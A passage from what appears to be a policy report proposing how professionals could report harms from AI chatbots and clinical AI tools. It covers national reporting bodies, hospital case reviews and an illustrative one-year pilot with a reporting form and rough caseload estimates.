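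Professionals may see little point in filing reports that nobody reads, but reading them is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that compulsory reporting of US cyber attacks will cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost. Reports can be useful if somebody analyses them. According to Dixon and Frase, New York's reporting data led to new rules to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part, after which such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Numbers that small could fall by chance, but without the reports nobody could have checked whether they fell at all.

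The main argument for sending reports to an AI agency is its technical knowledge. FAS, an American science policy group, has proposed a confidential national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies, researchers and the public could all report to it, and only government agencies would see sensitive details of AI systems. Its engineers could ask a developer the right questions about a model update, but they would need help to tell mania from the effects of a stimulant.

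Dixon and Frase prefer that reports go to an independent external body and that a separate agency investigate serious incidents. They model this agency on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which finds the causes of crashes and recommends changes but can't impose them. A similar board could investigate a suicide using both the full chat log and the medical history, without waiting years for a court case.

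A professional could send one report to an independent body, which would pass it to the developer and to any regulator with authority over the product. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing reports with specialist agencies and passing anonymised findings to other developers whose products might have the same fault. They also want existing schemes to combine their reports, because people tire of describing the same case to several offices.

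A body that received these reports would hold very sensitive information, which police, insurers and lawyers might want. A patient who feared that they would get it could reasonably refuse to discuss chatbots at all. The simplest protection is to collect little. Clinics can withhold patients' names, and the body can obtain a transcript only when it needs one and the patient agrees, then delete it after the investigation.

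### Review meetings inside hospitals

When a hospital's own AI tool fails, staff can start learning from the case before any outside body replies. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a bad outcome to find its causes without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI.

A clinician who notices an error or near miss would fill in a short form naming the tool and recording the input, the output and what a safe output would have been. The hospital would preserve the logs and software version if it could. A group including clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists would then work out what triggered the failure, how it happened, how it affected care and how to correct it. Someone at the hospital would be responsible for making the correction by a set date.

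One of their examples concerns methotrexate, a drug that some patients take once a week and that can be dangerous if they take it daily. The patient's medication history is incomplete, and the patient reports a pill bottle that gives a daily dose. The AI tool relies on the bottle and makes an unsafe recommendation to the doctor. The corrective actions include an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. A doctor who ignored the recommendation without reporting it would have protected one patient but left the tool unchanged.

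Mui and colleagues tested the scheme on only five illustrative cases. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both were co-authors who knew the scheme well. Mui and colleagues say hospitals still need to test it in practice. They exclude patients' own use of consumer chatbots. They describe the meetings as a way of learning from cases, not another reporting channel, so a hospital would still have to tell the supplier and the regulator about the methotrexate error.

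### An illustrative pilot

The following design is an illustration that nobody has run, and its numbers are rough guesses meant to show the likely scale. The Canadian Medical Devices Sentinel Network is a loose precedent, which Health Canada's *Adverse reactions, medical device incidents and health product recalls in Canada* names as one reason reports have increased.

The pilot would run for a year at 20 mental health clinics, 12 schools and eight legal or welfare advice centres. Staff would ask everyone, "In the past month, have you used an AI chatbot for advice, support or company, and has it made anything better or worse?" People could decline to answer. The sites would send only monthly totals, including the number of people who said a chatbot had helped. Each school would ask one year group and handle any worrying answer through its usual safeguarding procedure.

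If a member of staff suspected harm, they would complete a one-page form with these items:

- the reporter's job and contact details, and the person's age group;
- the product, the version if known, and the dates and approximate hours of use;
- what happened, in the reporter's own words, and how serious it was;
- what the chatbot wrote, and what a safe reply would have been;
- other possible explanations, and anything that changed at the same time;
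- whether a transcript exists, and what the person has agreed to share.

Clinics and advice centres could use the same form to report errors in their own AI tools. Staff at ten of these sites would also check 20 AI-drafted notes per site each month against what they remembered or had recorded, a total of 2,400 notes over the year.

A university public health department with no funding from AI companies would receive the forms. A clinician and an engineer would read each one within a week. The department's staff, not the clinic's, would remove names from transcripts. With the person's consent, they would send the case to the developer, which would have to acknowledge it within three working days and reply fully within 30 days. In its reply, the developer would state whether it had reproduced the failure, whether the current model still had it, and what the developer would do. Developers would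 have to agree to these terms in advance, and the department would publish the names of any that refused.

The estimate below assumes that staff ask 70% of people and complete a form for half of the suspected harms. The share used for clinics is ten times the share of Danish psychiatric patients whose notes suggested harm (about 0.07%), because staff would ask everyone. The shares for schools (0.5%) and advice centres (0.1%) are guesses.

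| Sites | People seen | People asked | Suspected harms | Completed forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clinics | 10,000 | 7,000 | 49 | 25 |
| 12 schools | 1,800 | 1,260 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 advice centres | 8,000 | 5,600 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 19,800 | 13,860 | 61 | About 30 |

Thirty forms is about one every 12 days. The pilot would produce three forms if harm is ten times rarer than the table assumes, and about 90 if it is three times more common. Checking the notes would add about seven cases if three in every 1,000 notes contained a serious error.

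The workload looks manageable. If the question takes one minute, a form ten minutes and a note check five minutes, the sites would spend about 440 hours in total over the year, an average of 11 hours each. Sites that check notes would spend more than the average, and a clinic that sees thousands of patients would spend more than a small school.

Thirty forms are too few to compare one chatbot with another. They are enough to test whether the process works, and the organisers should decide beforehand what would count as success:

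- Staff ask at least 70% of people.
- At least 80% of forms give both the product and the dates of use.
- Half of the cases reach the developer within two weeks of a professional noticing the harm.
- Companies reply fully and on time to at least 80% of the cases they receive.
- At least one report leads to a change in a product that the department can confirm by testing it.

No AI company seems to have published a precedent for the last target, although it sounds modest. If the forms are good but the replies are late or empty, the organisers should seek a legal duty to reply before they recruit more clinics.
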